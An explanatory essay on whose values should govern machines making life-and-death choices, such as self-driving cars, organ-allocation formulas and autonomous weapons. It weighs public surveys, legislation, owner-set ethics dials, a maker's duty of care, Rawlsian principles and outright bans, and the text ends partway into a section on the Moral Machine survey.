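# Whose Values Should Govern Machines That Make Life-and-Death Choices, and How Public Input, Law and Liability Can Be Combined

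## What a life-and-death choice by a machine is

A machine makes a life-and-death choice when it acts under a rule that people wrote beforehand and its action affects who dies, who is seriously injured and who survives. The machine takes in measurements, applies the rule and produces an output. Calling this a choice does not imply that it has a mind. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in line with moral requirements. Its best-known examples involve cars, but hospitals and armies face versions of the same problem.

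When an automated car drives between a cyclist and a lorry, moving away from the lorry brings it closer to the cyclist, and software sets its distance from each. A Google patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, claims a method in which a computer identifies an object on or near the road, estimates where the car will pass alongside it, and uses the object's characteristics to work out what distance to keep. In a related patent with the same title, the computer first classifies the neighbouring vehicle as a motorcycle, car or truck. A patent does not prove that any car on the road works this way, but it does help to show where the human decision lies. Engineers decide which kinds of neighbour get more room and how much more, and the passenger picks a destination, but nobody decides anything about this particular cyclist.

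A formula that ranks patients for a donor organ works on a slower timescale. When a liver becomes available, the formula scores each eligible patient on factors such as urgency, compatibility and time on the list, then ranks them. A committee chose the factors and their weights, doctors entered the data, and a surgeon can turn the organ down for the patient at the top. But the formula sets the order of these particular patients, whom the committee never met.

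An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when the two match. People write the description, and a commander decides whether, where and for how long to activate the weapon. After that, no person reviews a match before the weapon attacks, whereas the ranked patient still has a surgeon who can object.

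### A reflex and a rule

People died on roads, in hospital wards and on battlefields long before software was involved. A large part of what software changes is when the choice is made. A driver who swerves in half a second is not applying a policy, and if someone dies, a court judges her on what she could see and how long she had. A programmer has months to write a rule, and writes it before anyone knows whom it will affect. The rule then runs in every car of the fleet on every trip until somebody changes it. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, notes that software logic will replace the driver's instinct, and that programmers will sometimes have written it years before the crash.

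In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver facing such a choice. The car cannot stop in time, but the driver can still steer. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get out of the way. He turns and kills one person, but someone else would have died if he had driven straight on. Kohler concluded that the law certainly could not punish him. In 1951 another German criminal lawyer, Hans Welzel, imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, foreseeing that it will kill three workers there. Welzel did not think the official culpable either.

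These answers should not be read as instructions for a car. Kohler excused a driver who could not avoid killing someone. He did not find that turning right was better than turning left, and presumably he would have excused the opposite turn just as readily. An engineer who writes software for the same road does not have that excuse. She has to choose left, right, straight on, or some procedure for picking among them, and her choice will apply to every later group of people who stand in those places. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving made a similar point in 2017. It held that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably, and that such a judgement, made in retrospect about special circumstances, does not readily convert into a general rule for programmers.

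The difference matters more at scale. Suppose a rule adds one chance in ten million of a fatal crash to an ordinary manoeuvre, and a fleet performs that manoeuvre a hundred million times a year. The rule would cause about ten fatal crashes a year, though the added risk would be too small for anyone riding in one of the cars to notice. But people can read a written rule, argue about it and correct it before it hurts anyone, which they can't do with a driver's reflex.

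### What the trolley cases were for

Public discussion of such rules tends to begin with the case of a runaway tram, which comes from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even if it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot tested whether the doctrine was sound by comparing cases in which the same number of lives are at stake but the moral judgments differ.

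In the first pair, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he has an innocent man executed for a crime. Both can save five people at the expense of one. We say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but most of us are appalled at the thought of framing the innocent man. Why doesn't the reasoning that justifies the driver's choice also justify the execution?

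Foot thought the answer lay in the difference between a negative duty to refrain from injuring people and a positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so his conflict is between two negative duties, and the sensible course is to do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and in general our duty not to hurt people is stricter than our duty to help them.

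Her second pair of cases is medical. Doctors withhold a massive dose of a scarce drug from one patient because five others could each live on a fifth of it. That seems right, but it would be monstrous to kill a man and make a serum from his body to save the same five. The doctors with the drug are weighing aid against aid. A formula that ranks patients for an organ seems to do the same, since it injures nobody on the list but directs help to some and away from others. The car is closer to the tram, because it would inflict any injury itself. The weapon resembles neither, because whoever sends it out intends the harm. If Foot is even roughly right, a verdict about one of these machines needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

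Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, raised a problem for this solution. She compared the driver with a surgeon who could save five dying patients with the organs of one healthy young man, who has refused. Everyone she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Foot can explain this, because the driver kills whatever he does, while the surgeon would kill one when he could let five die. But suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander is at the switch. She would kill one person by throwing it and let five die by doing nothing. On the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, she must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought that she may. Thomson's "trolley problem" is the question of why the bystander may throw the switch although the surgeon may not operate.

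She then tried a Kantian answer, that the surgeon acts wrongly by treating the young man merely as a means. The surgeon's rescue would fail without the young man, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. To test this answer, Thomson imagined a side track that loops back to the main line, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs the man too, but Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. The puzzle remains open. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that Thomson eventually came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and argues that her later view is also mistaken.

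Foot and Thomson took the verdicts as given and looked for the principle behind them; they were not trying to tell anyone what to build. An engineer who programs a car to follow the verdict from the tram case is therefore treating a premise of the argument as its conclusion. The people Thomson asked agreed that the driver may turn but disagreed about whether he must, so their verdict would allow an engineer to write the code either way. Thomson also added the condition that other things be equal. That condition would fail if, for example, the five were gangsters in workmen's clothes who had tied the one man to the track, and a car's sensors could not detect that.

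The trolley cases also differ from driving because their outcomes are certain, with everyone on the chosen track dying. Foot herself remarked that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold and cling on. A car always operates under that kind of uncertainty. In Goodall's example, the software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Verdicts about the trolley cases don't help to decide whether the car should change lanes.

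The cases are still useful for testing a proposed rule. Goodall applies the rule "maximise safety at all times" to a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The car will always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair to the rider who took precautions, and it is better to discover this before real cars follow the rule.

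### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many engineers consider the whole discussion irrelevant. Drivers hardly ever face a forced choice between two deaths, and a car that keeps to a safe speed with working brakes should face one even less often. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the trolley problem distracts from how autonomous cars work and from the real ethical questions about putting them on city streets, which have little in common with trolley dilemmas.

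This seems largely correct as an argument against the trolley problem, but it fails as an argument against machine ethics. Goodall, who shares much of the complaint, explains why. Where a car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle in front all carry some risk of a crash. Once those settings are in software, any imbalance in the risk eventually leads to an imbalance in actual crashes. He discusses a patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because that would be the milder collision. Over millions of miles, truck drivers could then expect slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. The software has moved risk from one group to another, and no one in either group agreed to it. This is called risk distribution, meaning how a machine's ordinary behaviour divides the chance of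 harm among the people near it.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, roughly estimate the size of the effect. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculated it separately for each road user, since a crash between a car and a bicycle affects the two people involved very differently. They then simulated an automated car in 683 traffic scenarios, with the goal of minimising the risk to itself, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Compared with the car that minimised only its own risk, the car that minimised the average took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the car minimising only its own risk turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the car minimising the average stopped and let it pass. The car that minimised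 only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because it took on so much itself.

These percentages come from a simulation in which the other traffic did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how unsure other road users were about what the car would do next. Real crash rates could be quite different. But the car, the roads and the traffic were the same in every run, and changing one goal was enough to change who bore the risk.

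The resulting driving can look ordinary. In one scenario in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car follows a cyclist along a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. Without ethical constraints, the software tried to overtake at the first opening and passed uncomfortably close, but with them it stayed behind the bicycle. The cyclist was clearly safer with the constraints, even though no one had to choose between deaths.

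The choice of tyres also affects who dies, so what counts as a life-and-death choice is a matter of degree. But better tyres make nearly everyone safer, while a shift in lane position helps one road user at the expense of another and so needs to be justified to the person who loses by it. The objection that true dilemmas are rare applies to cars, but not to organ waiting lists, where patients outnumber organs and every organ that arrives presents a dilemma.

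### What people believe and what is right

Showing that most people favor such a rule is not enough to justify it. The Moral Machine, an online survey that has gathered some 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes, shows how much one can learn about what people believe, but not whether they are right. Goodall cites surveys in which respondents disagreed strongly over how much risk a passenger should bear to protect pedestrians, and they cannot all be correct. Even unanimous agreement would not settle the question, since whole societies have agreed on things that their descendants found appalling.

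What people believe still matters. Foot and Thomson both reason from what people find obvious, so they treat a firm and widely shared judgement as evidence, though it may be overruled. Some people told Thomson they felt more uneasy about turning the trolley in her looped-track case, and she overruled that reaction. Belief also affects whether the public will tolerate a machine, and perhaps whether anyone has the authority to impose it on them. These are separate questions, and writers on the subject easily confuse them. Tolksdorf and colleagues, for instance, judge the behaviour of their balanced car to be a prerequisite for social acceptance. A simulation cannot establish that, and even if it could, it would not show whether the car treats the cyclist fairly.

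In practice, a rule of this kind develops in four layers. Stakeholder input collects the judgements of anyone the machine's choices may affect, and of those who build, own, insure or regulate it. Legislation sets limits that no rule may cross. A German statute of 2021, for example, bars cars from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. Regulation turns those limits into technical requirements that an authority can check before and after a machine enters service. Liability determines who pays when the machine still does harm, which gives its maker a reason to care how the rule was written.

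## Who should decide: six answers

These four layers show where each kind of decision gets written down, but not who has the right to make it. Suppose most people in a survey want a car to spare the larger group, judges in past cases have refused to excuse killing one person to save others, and the car's buyer wants it to protect her children. Somebody's view has to prevail, and there are six main answers about whose it should be. Each has serious defenders.

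### The people who bear the risk

Pedestrians surely have the strongest claim to a say in how self-driving cars make life-and-death choices, because they face the danger and get the least in return. They don't choose the car or see its software, and unlike a buyer, who can decline the car, they can avoid the risk only by staying off the street. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, argue along these lines. They call for a global conversation in which people tell companies and policymakers what they prefer, before cars start making such choices. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this passage and disputes it.

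Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) made an early and influential attempt to find out what people want in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys with 1,928 US residents, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose towards the first survey's 76% as the number of pedestrians grew.

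The researchers then asked what people would buy. In the third survey (259 people), participants who imagined a family member riding with them still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that kills its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma because everyone gains if all cars minimise deaths, but each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't.

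The last two surveys covered legal enforcement of self-sacrifice. Participants in the fifth (376 people) rated self-sacrifice as highly moral, with a median of 70, whether a human or an algorithm performed it. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a regulation enforcing self-sacrifice and 21 with one.

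These participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and they were judging crashes whose outcomes were certain. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they surveyed people when the issue was very new to the public. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who says that the public should decide, because the same people gave one answer as moral judges, another as customers and a third as citizens who would have to live under the law. Whoever commissions a survey has to choose which of those questions to ask, and much of the result depends on that choice.

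John Harris, a British philosopher, thinks the exercise is misconceived. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), a reply to Awad and colleagues, he breaks their argument into four steps. First, researchers find out what the public would prefer to happen. Second, they claim that the public accepts cars programmed that way. Third, they treat this acceptance as a moral licence. Fourth, they treat the licence as permission to program cars that condemn some people outside the vehicle. Harris argues that every step fails, and that it is a mistake to treat cars in the experiment as having powers of decision.

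The move from acceptance to licence looks like the weakest of the four. Harris himself offered a good test of it in 1975, in a thought experiment that Bracanović retells. In the "survival lottery", a computer draws the number of a healthy citizen whenever two or more dying patients need organs, and doctors kill that citizen to save them. Even if 70% of respondents approved of the lottery, it is hard to see how that would give the doctors a right to the organs of the person drawn, particularly if she had voted no.

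A defender of public input can accept all this and still keep most of the position. She can argue that people exposed to a danger have standing to refuse it, and that nobody can know what they would refuse without asking them. She doesn't have to claim that a majority makes a rule right. A survey is then a way to find objections, and an engineer who ignores it may impose a risk that nearly everyone exposed to it would reject. It also matters who gets asked, because the volunteers who answer an online questionnaire are seldom the people who will share their streets with a particular fleet.

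### Legislatures and courts

A carmaker has no more authority to decide which strangers will die than a maker of surgical instruments has to decide who gets a liver. Elected legislators do have some authority over strangers, because they publish their rules, apply them to everyone, and can lose office over them, and because people who believe a rule has wronged them can take their claim to court. Bonnefon and his co-authors point out that governments already make such trade-offs, for example by requiring vaccination before children start school, although some parents object to the small risk to their own child.

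Legislators also have existing law to work from. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, starts from the principles that Anglo-American judges and jurists have developed for emergencies in which every option harms someone. The doctrine of necessity sometimes excuses or justifies an act that would otherwise be a crime, because it was the only way to avoid something worse. It has strict limits where lives are concerned. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a dying cabin boy to eat him and survive. Santoni de Sio argues that the law generally does not allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, so he rejects programming cars simply to minimise deaths. A legislature that followed the case law would therefore write different rules from one that followed the survey answers about morality.

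The German ethics commission of 2017 was interested in legal limits, but said it would be very paternalistic for the state to prescribe the correct ethical choice for every car. This would take a moral decision away from citizens in the situations where they might most want to make it. Bracanović goes further and argues, following Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means, that sacrificing one person for others is wrong no matter who decides, including the state.

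That objection is strongest against a statute that commands a sacrifice. A statute that only prohibits something, such as ranking people by age or sex, selects no one for death. Much of what people want from legislators in this area is prohibitions, which Bracanović's argument would still allow. It would rule out laws that order cars to offset lives, that is, to accept the death of some people because it saves a larger number of others.

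Bonnefon and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. If buyers avoid regulated cars, the regulation may cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule that makes them minimise deaths in dilemmas would prevent another 10. If the rule delays the cars by one year, the extra 10 lives saved each year would take a century to make up for the 1,000 lost. But the figures of 59 and 21 measure what people said about a product they had never seen. Some passengers will also hail automated taxis instead of buying a car, and they may not ask about the software.

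### The owner, through an adjustable setting

Some philosophers and lawyers would let the person in the car decide, on grounds of autonomy. They argue that in a free society neither the government nor a manufacturer has the standing to settle a moral question on which reasonable people disagree, and that a driver today makes the choice herself. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) add a legal argument based on a comparison of a driver, a programmer and a passenger in the same crash.

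Contissa and his co-authors consider three situations in which a car must either stay on course or swerve. In the first, staying on course kills several pedestrians and swerving kills one passer-by. In the second, staying on course kills one pedestrian and swerving kills the car's own passenger. In the third, staying on course kills several pedestrians and swerving kills the passenger. A human driver who did nothing to create the danger could legally justify staying on course in all three. In the first she refrains from actively killing the passer-by, and in the other two she acts from necessity to save her own life. A programmer has a weaker defence because he chose the outcome deliberately and in advance, so he can't say that he merely let the car continue, and his own life was never in danger. Contissa and his co-authors think that no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several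 pedestrians to save one passenger, even though the law might well excuse a driver who did the same.

Their knob is meant to give the choice back to someone who has that defence. Its three settings are altruistic, in which the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others; egoistic, in which it always saves its passengers; and impartial, in which it minimises deaths. In the first situation, where the passenger is in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. In the other two situations, the passenger could invoke necessity against a criminal charge but might still have to compensate the victims. Her insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

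Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and the life of a third party gets the weight 1 − *x*. For each course of action, the car multiplies the weight of the person it endangers by that person's chance of dying, then picks the course with the lower result. In their example the passenger sets *x* at 0.6, which values her life at one and a half times a stranger's. If swerving gives her a 0.5 chance of dying and going straight gives the stranger a 0.9 chance, the products are

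- swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- go straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

and the car swerves. If the stranger's chance of dying falls to 0.7, the second product drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although the stranger is still more likely to die than the passenger would have been. With equal weights it would have swerved. Numbers of people enter by multiplication. With four passengers and two strangers, the original products become 1.20 and 0.72, so the car goes straight.

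The idea has had some popular appeal. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted to choose how their car would behave in an emergency, 33% wanted lawmakers to decide and 12% wanted the car maker to decide. The article doesn't give the sample size or sampling method, so these percentages are weak evidence of public opinion.

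Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, uses the same survey to explain why such a dial is tempting. A maker that programs the car to swerve has killed someone, and one that lets it continue has ignored people it could have saved, so either way it would like the customer to take the blame. Lin objects that the dial shifts the burden without removing it. The maker, which designed and sold the options, could still be at fault for offering a setting that nobody should choose. The owner loses the excuse that Kohler's driver had, because she decided with time to think whom her car would put at risk. Her decision in advance also weakens the legal argument for the knob. Contissa et al. list a present danger as a common requirement of the necessity defence, and there is none when the passenger turns the dial. They answer that she anticipated the danger, but a court could easily take that as evidence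 against her.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object to the dial for a different reason, which would hold even if every owner had an unimpeachable legal defence. They think that personal settings trap people in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if none had. Suppose three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars meet in such a way that everyone in one of them will die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, one person dies when the car carrying two determines the outcome, and two people die when the other car does. Each case is equally likely, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5 under selfish settings, compared with 1 under the shared rule. Pan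 (2022) gives the same figures in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on the argument.

We can see the trap by following one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, as she plays against everyone else on the road. A car with two people in it protects them under either setting, because that also minimises deaths. So Johanna's setting matters only when she is alone, which happens one time in three, and her car makes the choice, which happens in half of those cases. On these assumptions, her chance of dying in such an encounter is as follows.

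| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own car |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects her own car** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others do, Johanna lowers her risk by a sixth of the total if she protects her own car. The other two face the same payoffs, so all three protect their own cars, and each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Good intentions don't help much, because a person who starts out willing to sacrifice herself will notice that others are taking advantage of her. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government has to impose one setting on all cars, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

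The arithmetic is right, but it depends on Johanna not knowing where she will sit. A woman who always commutes alone is certain to die in this encounter under the mandatory rule, but has an even chance of surviving if everyone chooses a selfish setting. The rule is in her interest only if she reasons as though she might have been any of the three people. The table also doesn't fit pedestrians, who have no setting to trade for someone else's restraint, so a bargain among motorists might leave them out. Both problems suggest that the case for a mandatory setting rests more on fairness than on each person's self-interest.

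The knob's supporters could respond by removing its selfish settings. Owners could still choose any setting from impartial to altruistic, so they could give up their own lives for others, which most people would admire, but they could no longer raise a stranger's risk to protect themselves. The dilemma would then disappear. But this version would disappoint most of the customers in the surveys, who wanted to choose so that they could protect themselves.

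### The maker, bound by the duty every driver owes

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, doubts that society needs to invent new values for cars, because over more than a century of driving, courts have worked out in detail what drivers owe each other. His project with the Ford Motor Company, which produced *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), began with Ford's policy of always following the law. According to *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a Stanford HAI interview with Gerdes, this raised the questions of whether the policy applies to automated driving and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law. The team looked beyond the traffic code to appeal decisions and jury instructions, and found that these centre on a duty of care to other road users.

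In his talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes says that the duty of care in the United States requires a driver to act reasonably, keep a lookout, and control the vehicle's speed and motion. He thinks this already answers the question of how safe is safe enough. The maker's job is to turn reasonableness into engineering terms, and he offers a simple model for doing this that leaves developers some freedom to differ.

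This approach changes the trolley problem, because a car that owes care to everyone has no reason to compare the worth of the people around it. If a cyclist swerves into its path, the car should brake, and it may cross a solid line into an empty lane, since the line is there to keep people safe. But if a woman is walking on the pavement, the car owes her the same care as before, and the cyclist's mistake doesn't entitle it to drive at her. The car need never count the people on each side. The approach also gives the maker a defence it could state in court without embarrassment, which is perhaps why a car company was willing to help write it.

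Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car must expose its own passengers to a small risk to protect other road users, when the combined risk to the others is as large or larger. A duty not to harm others doesn't obviously settle this, because Foot's distinction between not injuring people and helping them blurs in everyday driving. A car that moves half a metre towards a lorry to give a cyclist more room is less likely to hit her, but it also exposes its passengers to some risk for her benefit, and a duty to "act reasonably" doesn't specify how much risk they should bear.

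So the maker still sets the numbers, and it has a commercial interest in them. Contissa and colleagues point out that the passenger chooses which car to buy or rent, so the market pushes makers towards protecting passengers. A defender of the duty of care can reply that judges and juries will review the maker's numbers after a crash, as they review a driver's conduct now. Some writers think the threat of damages would be enough to guide makers. But review after a crash works best when someone can see the fault, and no single crash would reveal that a fleet leaves cyclists slightly too little room.

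### Principles that people would choose under fair conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a different test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based on the principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know general facts about the world, but not their own class, talents, health or idea of a good life, so nobody could tilt the principles in her own favour. Whatever they agreed on would be fair because of the conditions under which they chose it. For machines, the veil would hide whether you will be the passenger or the cyclist, or where you will stand on the waiting list for a liver. Surveys have no authority on this view, because people answer them knowing whether they own a car.

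Derek Leben turned the idea into a procedure in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival for each possible action. It then chooses the action that a self-interested person would accept if she didn't know which of those people she was. Leben, like Rawls, thinks she would choose the option that leaves the worst-off person best off, a rule called maximin. Suppose a car can go straight, which leaves each of five pedestrians a 50% chance of survival and its passenger unharmed, or swerve, which leaves its passenger a 40% chance and the pedestrians unharmed. The lowest chance of survival is 50% if it goes straight and 40% if it swerves, so under maximin it goes straight.

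But going straight means 2.5 expected deaths, against 0.6 for swerving. Someone behind the veil who had an equal chance of being any of the six would face about a 42% risk of dying if the car goes straight and 10% if it swerves, so it seems she would choose to swerve. Gogoll and Müller also reason about what people would agree to, and they arrive at minimising harm. The veil removes bias, but it doesn't determine how cautious the people behind it should be, and in this example the rule for five pedestrians depends entirely on that. Rawls was cautious because he objected to any scheme in which larger gains for many outweigh the sacrifices of a few, which he thought ignored the distinction between persons. But he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't clear that the same caution suits a choice that takes half a second.

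Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), applies this line of thought to artificial intelligence generally. He thinks designers need principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than the true moral theory, and he considers choice behind a veil of ignorance as one way to find them. Someone still has to run the procedure. Drawing partly on Gabriel's work, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), describe a "challenge of authority selection", the problem of who may legitimately choose the values when it is impractical for everyone to take part. They conclude that whichever authority chooses them may fail to represent all views. An imaginary agreement also binds people less firmly than a real one, since a cyclist, for example, could fairly object that she never took part and that a philosopher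 supplied the result.

Experiments can partly answer her by putting real people in something like that position. Laura Weidinger and colleagues did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), with 2,508 participants in five studies. Participants belonged to groups whose members had unequal prospects in a harvesting task, and each chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant could either maximize the total harvest or give priority to the worst-off member. Participants who didn't know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who did, and more often cited fairness as a reason. They were also more likely to keep their choice after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it. Neither their attitude to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference.

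The worst-off participant in these studies ended up with a smaller harvest, so the results don't show what people would choose when the worst position is death. They do show that the veil can work as a way to find out what people would choose, as well as a thought experiment. This brings the answer closer to the claim that the affected public should decide, because Weidinger's participants were members of the public whose answers changed with what they knew at the time.

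### No machine at all

A sixth group rejects an assumption behind the other five answers, that somebody may write a rule for the machine. When one person kills another, we can ask her why, judge her reasons, and punish or forgive her, and she may have to live with what she did. A machine can't take part in any of this. Van Lier and colleagues describe a moral agent as one that can tell right from wrong and choose accordingly, which is why we can give it duties and hold it accountable. They consider it unrealistic to expect engineers to build one. If someone must answer for a death, people should not leave the choice to a machine that can never answer for it.

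The case for this view is strongest in war. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that makes its own decisions. The programmer couldn't control what it would do, the commander couldn't predict it, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. Many campaigners and some governments share this conclusion and have raised it in international negotiations.

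Bracanović defends a version of the view for cars. He would allow self-driving cars but not "ethics settings", meaning any pre-programmed rule that enables a car to choose one life over another. Part of his case is the Kantian one. A customer can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza for wages, but not that the driver consents to being run over so that the customer's car stops before it hits a truck. His other argument is aimed at people who do count consequences. Most utilitarians reject killing one healthy patient to save five, because people who heard of the practice would fear hospitals. Peter Singer similarly argues that if adults were kidnapped from parks for experiments, everyone who entered a park would be afraid. Bracanović suggests that if people knew any passing car might sacrifice them, their fear would also count against ethics settings.

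This second argument seems much weaker than the first. People already walk beside traffic, where a careless driver could kill them, and few live in terror. If automated cars killed far fewer people overall, a rule for rare dilemmas might frighten people less than drunk drivers do now.

A more basic difficulty is that a car without specific instructions must still have some default reaction, as Pan notes in summarising Gogoll and Müller. A car that always brakes in its lane will sometimes kill five people when it could have killed one, and its engineers can foresee that. Bracanović's supporters can still reply that a rule to brake in lane, unlike one that compares the people on each side, doesn't refer to anyone or sacrifice one person to save another. For someone who shares Foot's sense that injuring people is worse than failing to save them, that difference may be enough to justify the braking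 rule, even when five people die.

One of Bracanović's thought experiments is also a problem for those who care mainly about having a human in charge. He imagines a device that freezes time so that a committee of experts can examine every dilemma at leisure before the crash. He thinks the committee would be using people merely as means if it chose among them without their consent, just as a mandatory setting would. If so, the choice itself is wrong, and having a human answer for it afterwards doesn't put it right. Human judgement can also be worse than a formula. In 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described in *Life* how a Seattle committee chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, then extremely scarce, and how its members considered things like income, marital status and church attendance. A published formula would at least have let patients see the criteria and object.

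So the case for requiring a human decision is stronger for some machines than for others. Someone has to choose who receives a donated organ, and a rule that people can inspect may well be fairer than a surgeon's discretion. In a car crash, no human could react in time, so removing the car's rule would only leave a different default. With weapons, a commander can usually hold off an attack until a person has looked at the target, so requiring a human decision is practical and hard to argue against.

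### Which answers can share the work

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "who decides?" as a single question. The table lists the role each answer gives to the public, the state, the maker and the owner.

| Who decides | Public | State | Maker | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected public | Says which risks it accepts | Turns the result into law | Programs it | Has the same say as anyone else |
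| Legislatures and courts | Votes, and sues when harmed | Sets the rule and hears disputes | Complies | Has no choice |
| The owner | Bears the risk without a say | Decides which settings are legal | Builds the dial | Sets it, and may have to pay |
| The maker under a duty of care | Receives care, and sits on juries | Defines the duty through statutes and cases | Turns the duty into software | Has no choice |
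| Principles chosen under fair conditions | Takes part behind a veil, or judges the reasoning | Adopts the principles | Builds them in | Gets no special weight |
| No machine | Is protected from selection by machines | Forbids the function | Leaves it out | Keeps the decision, or hands it to another person |

Public input and legislation combine easily. Surveys and workshops can show legislators which risks people would refuse, and legislators have the authority to act on the results. Before they do, choice behind a veil can be used to check whether the public's answers depend on who already owns a car. A legislature can't specify how much room a car should leave a cyclist on every road, but under a duty of care the maker can work that out within limits that others have set. Gerdes's approach is itself such a combination, since the state sets the duty and the maker translates it.

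Bracanović's ban on choosing between lives is also largely compatible with the duty of care. A car can keep a lookout and control its speed without any rule that compares the people it might hit. The two positions differ only on everyday risk, where the engineer still has to divide small risks between passengers and strangers.

The full adjustable dial is much harder to fit in, because a mandatory setting rules it out by definition, and so does a law against favouring a car's occupants. The shortened dial, which runs only from impartial to altruistic, is compatible with both the duty of care and legislated limits, as long as the legislature hasn't fixed a single setting for everyone and the altruistic end never endangers a passenger who didn't choose it. For example, a parent could use it to risk her own life, but presumably not her child's.

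A complete ban can't be combined with any other answer for the same function, since nobody needs to choose values for a function that doesn't exist. But a government can ban one function and choose a different answer for another. It could consistently forbid weapons that select human targets and require a published formula for allocating donor livers, because a commander can hold fire, while a liver has to go to somebody.

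## Asking people what the machine should do

A legislature that wants to know which risks people would refuse has to ask them, and their answers depend a good deal on how it asks. Elicitation means finding out what people judge right, whether by survey, workshop or paired comparison. The person who designs the elicitation decides whom to ask, what to show them, which answers to allow, and whether they can learn about the issue and debate it before answering.

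### Whom to ask

The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody is going to die. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues opened it in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

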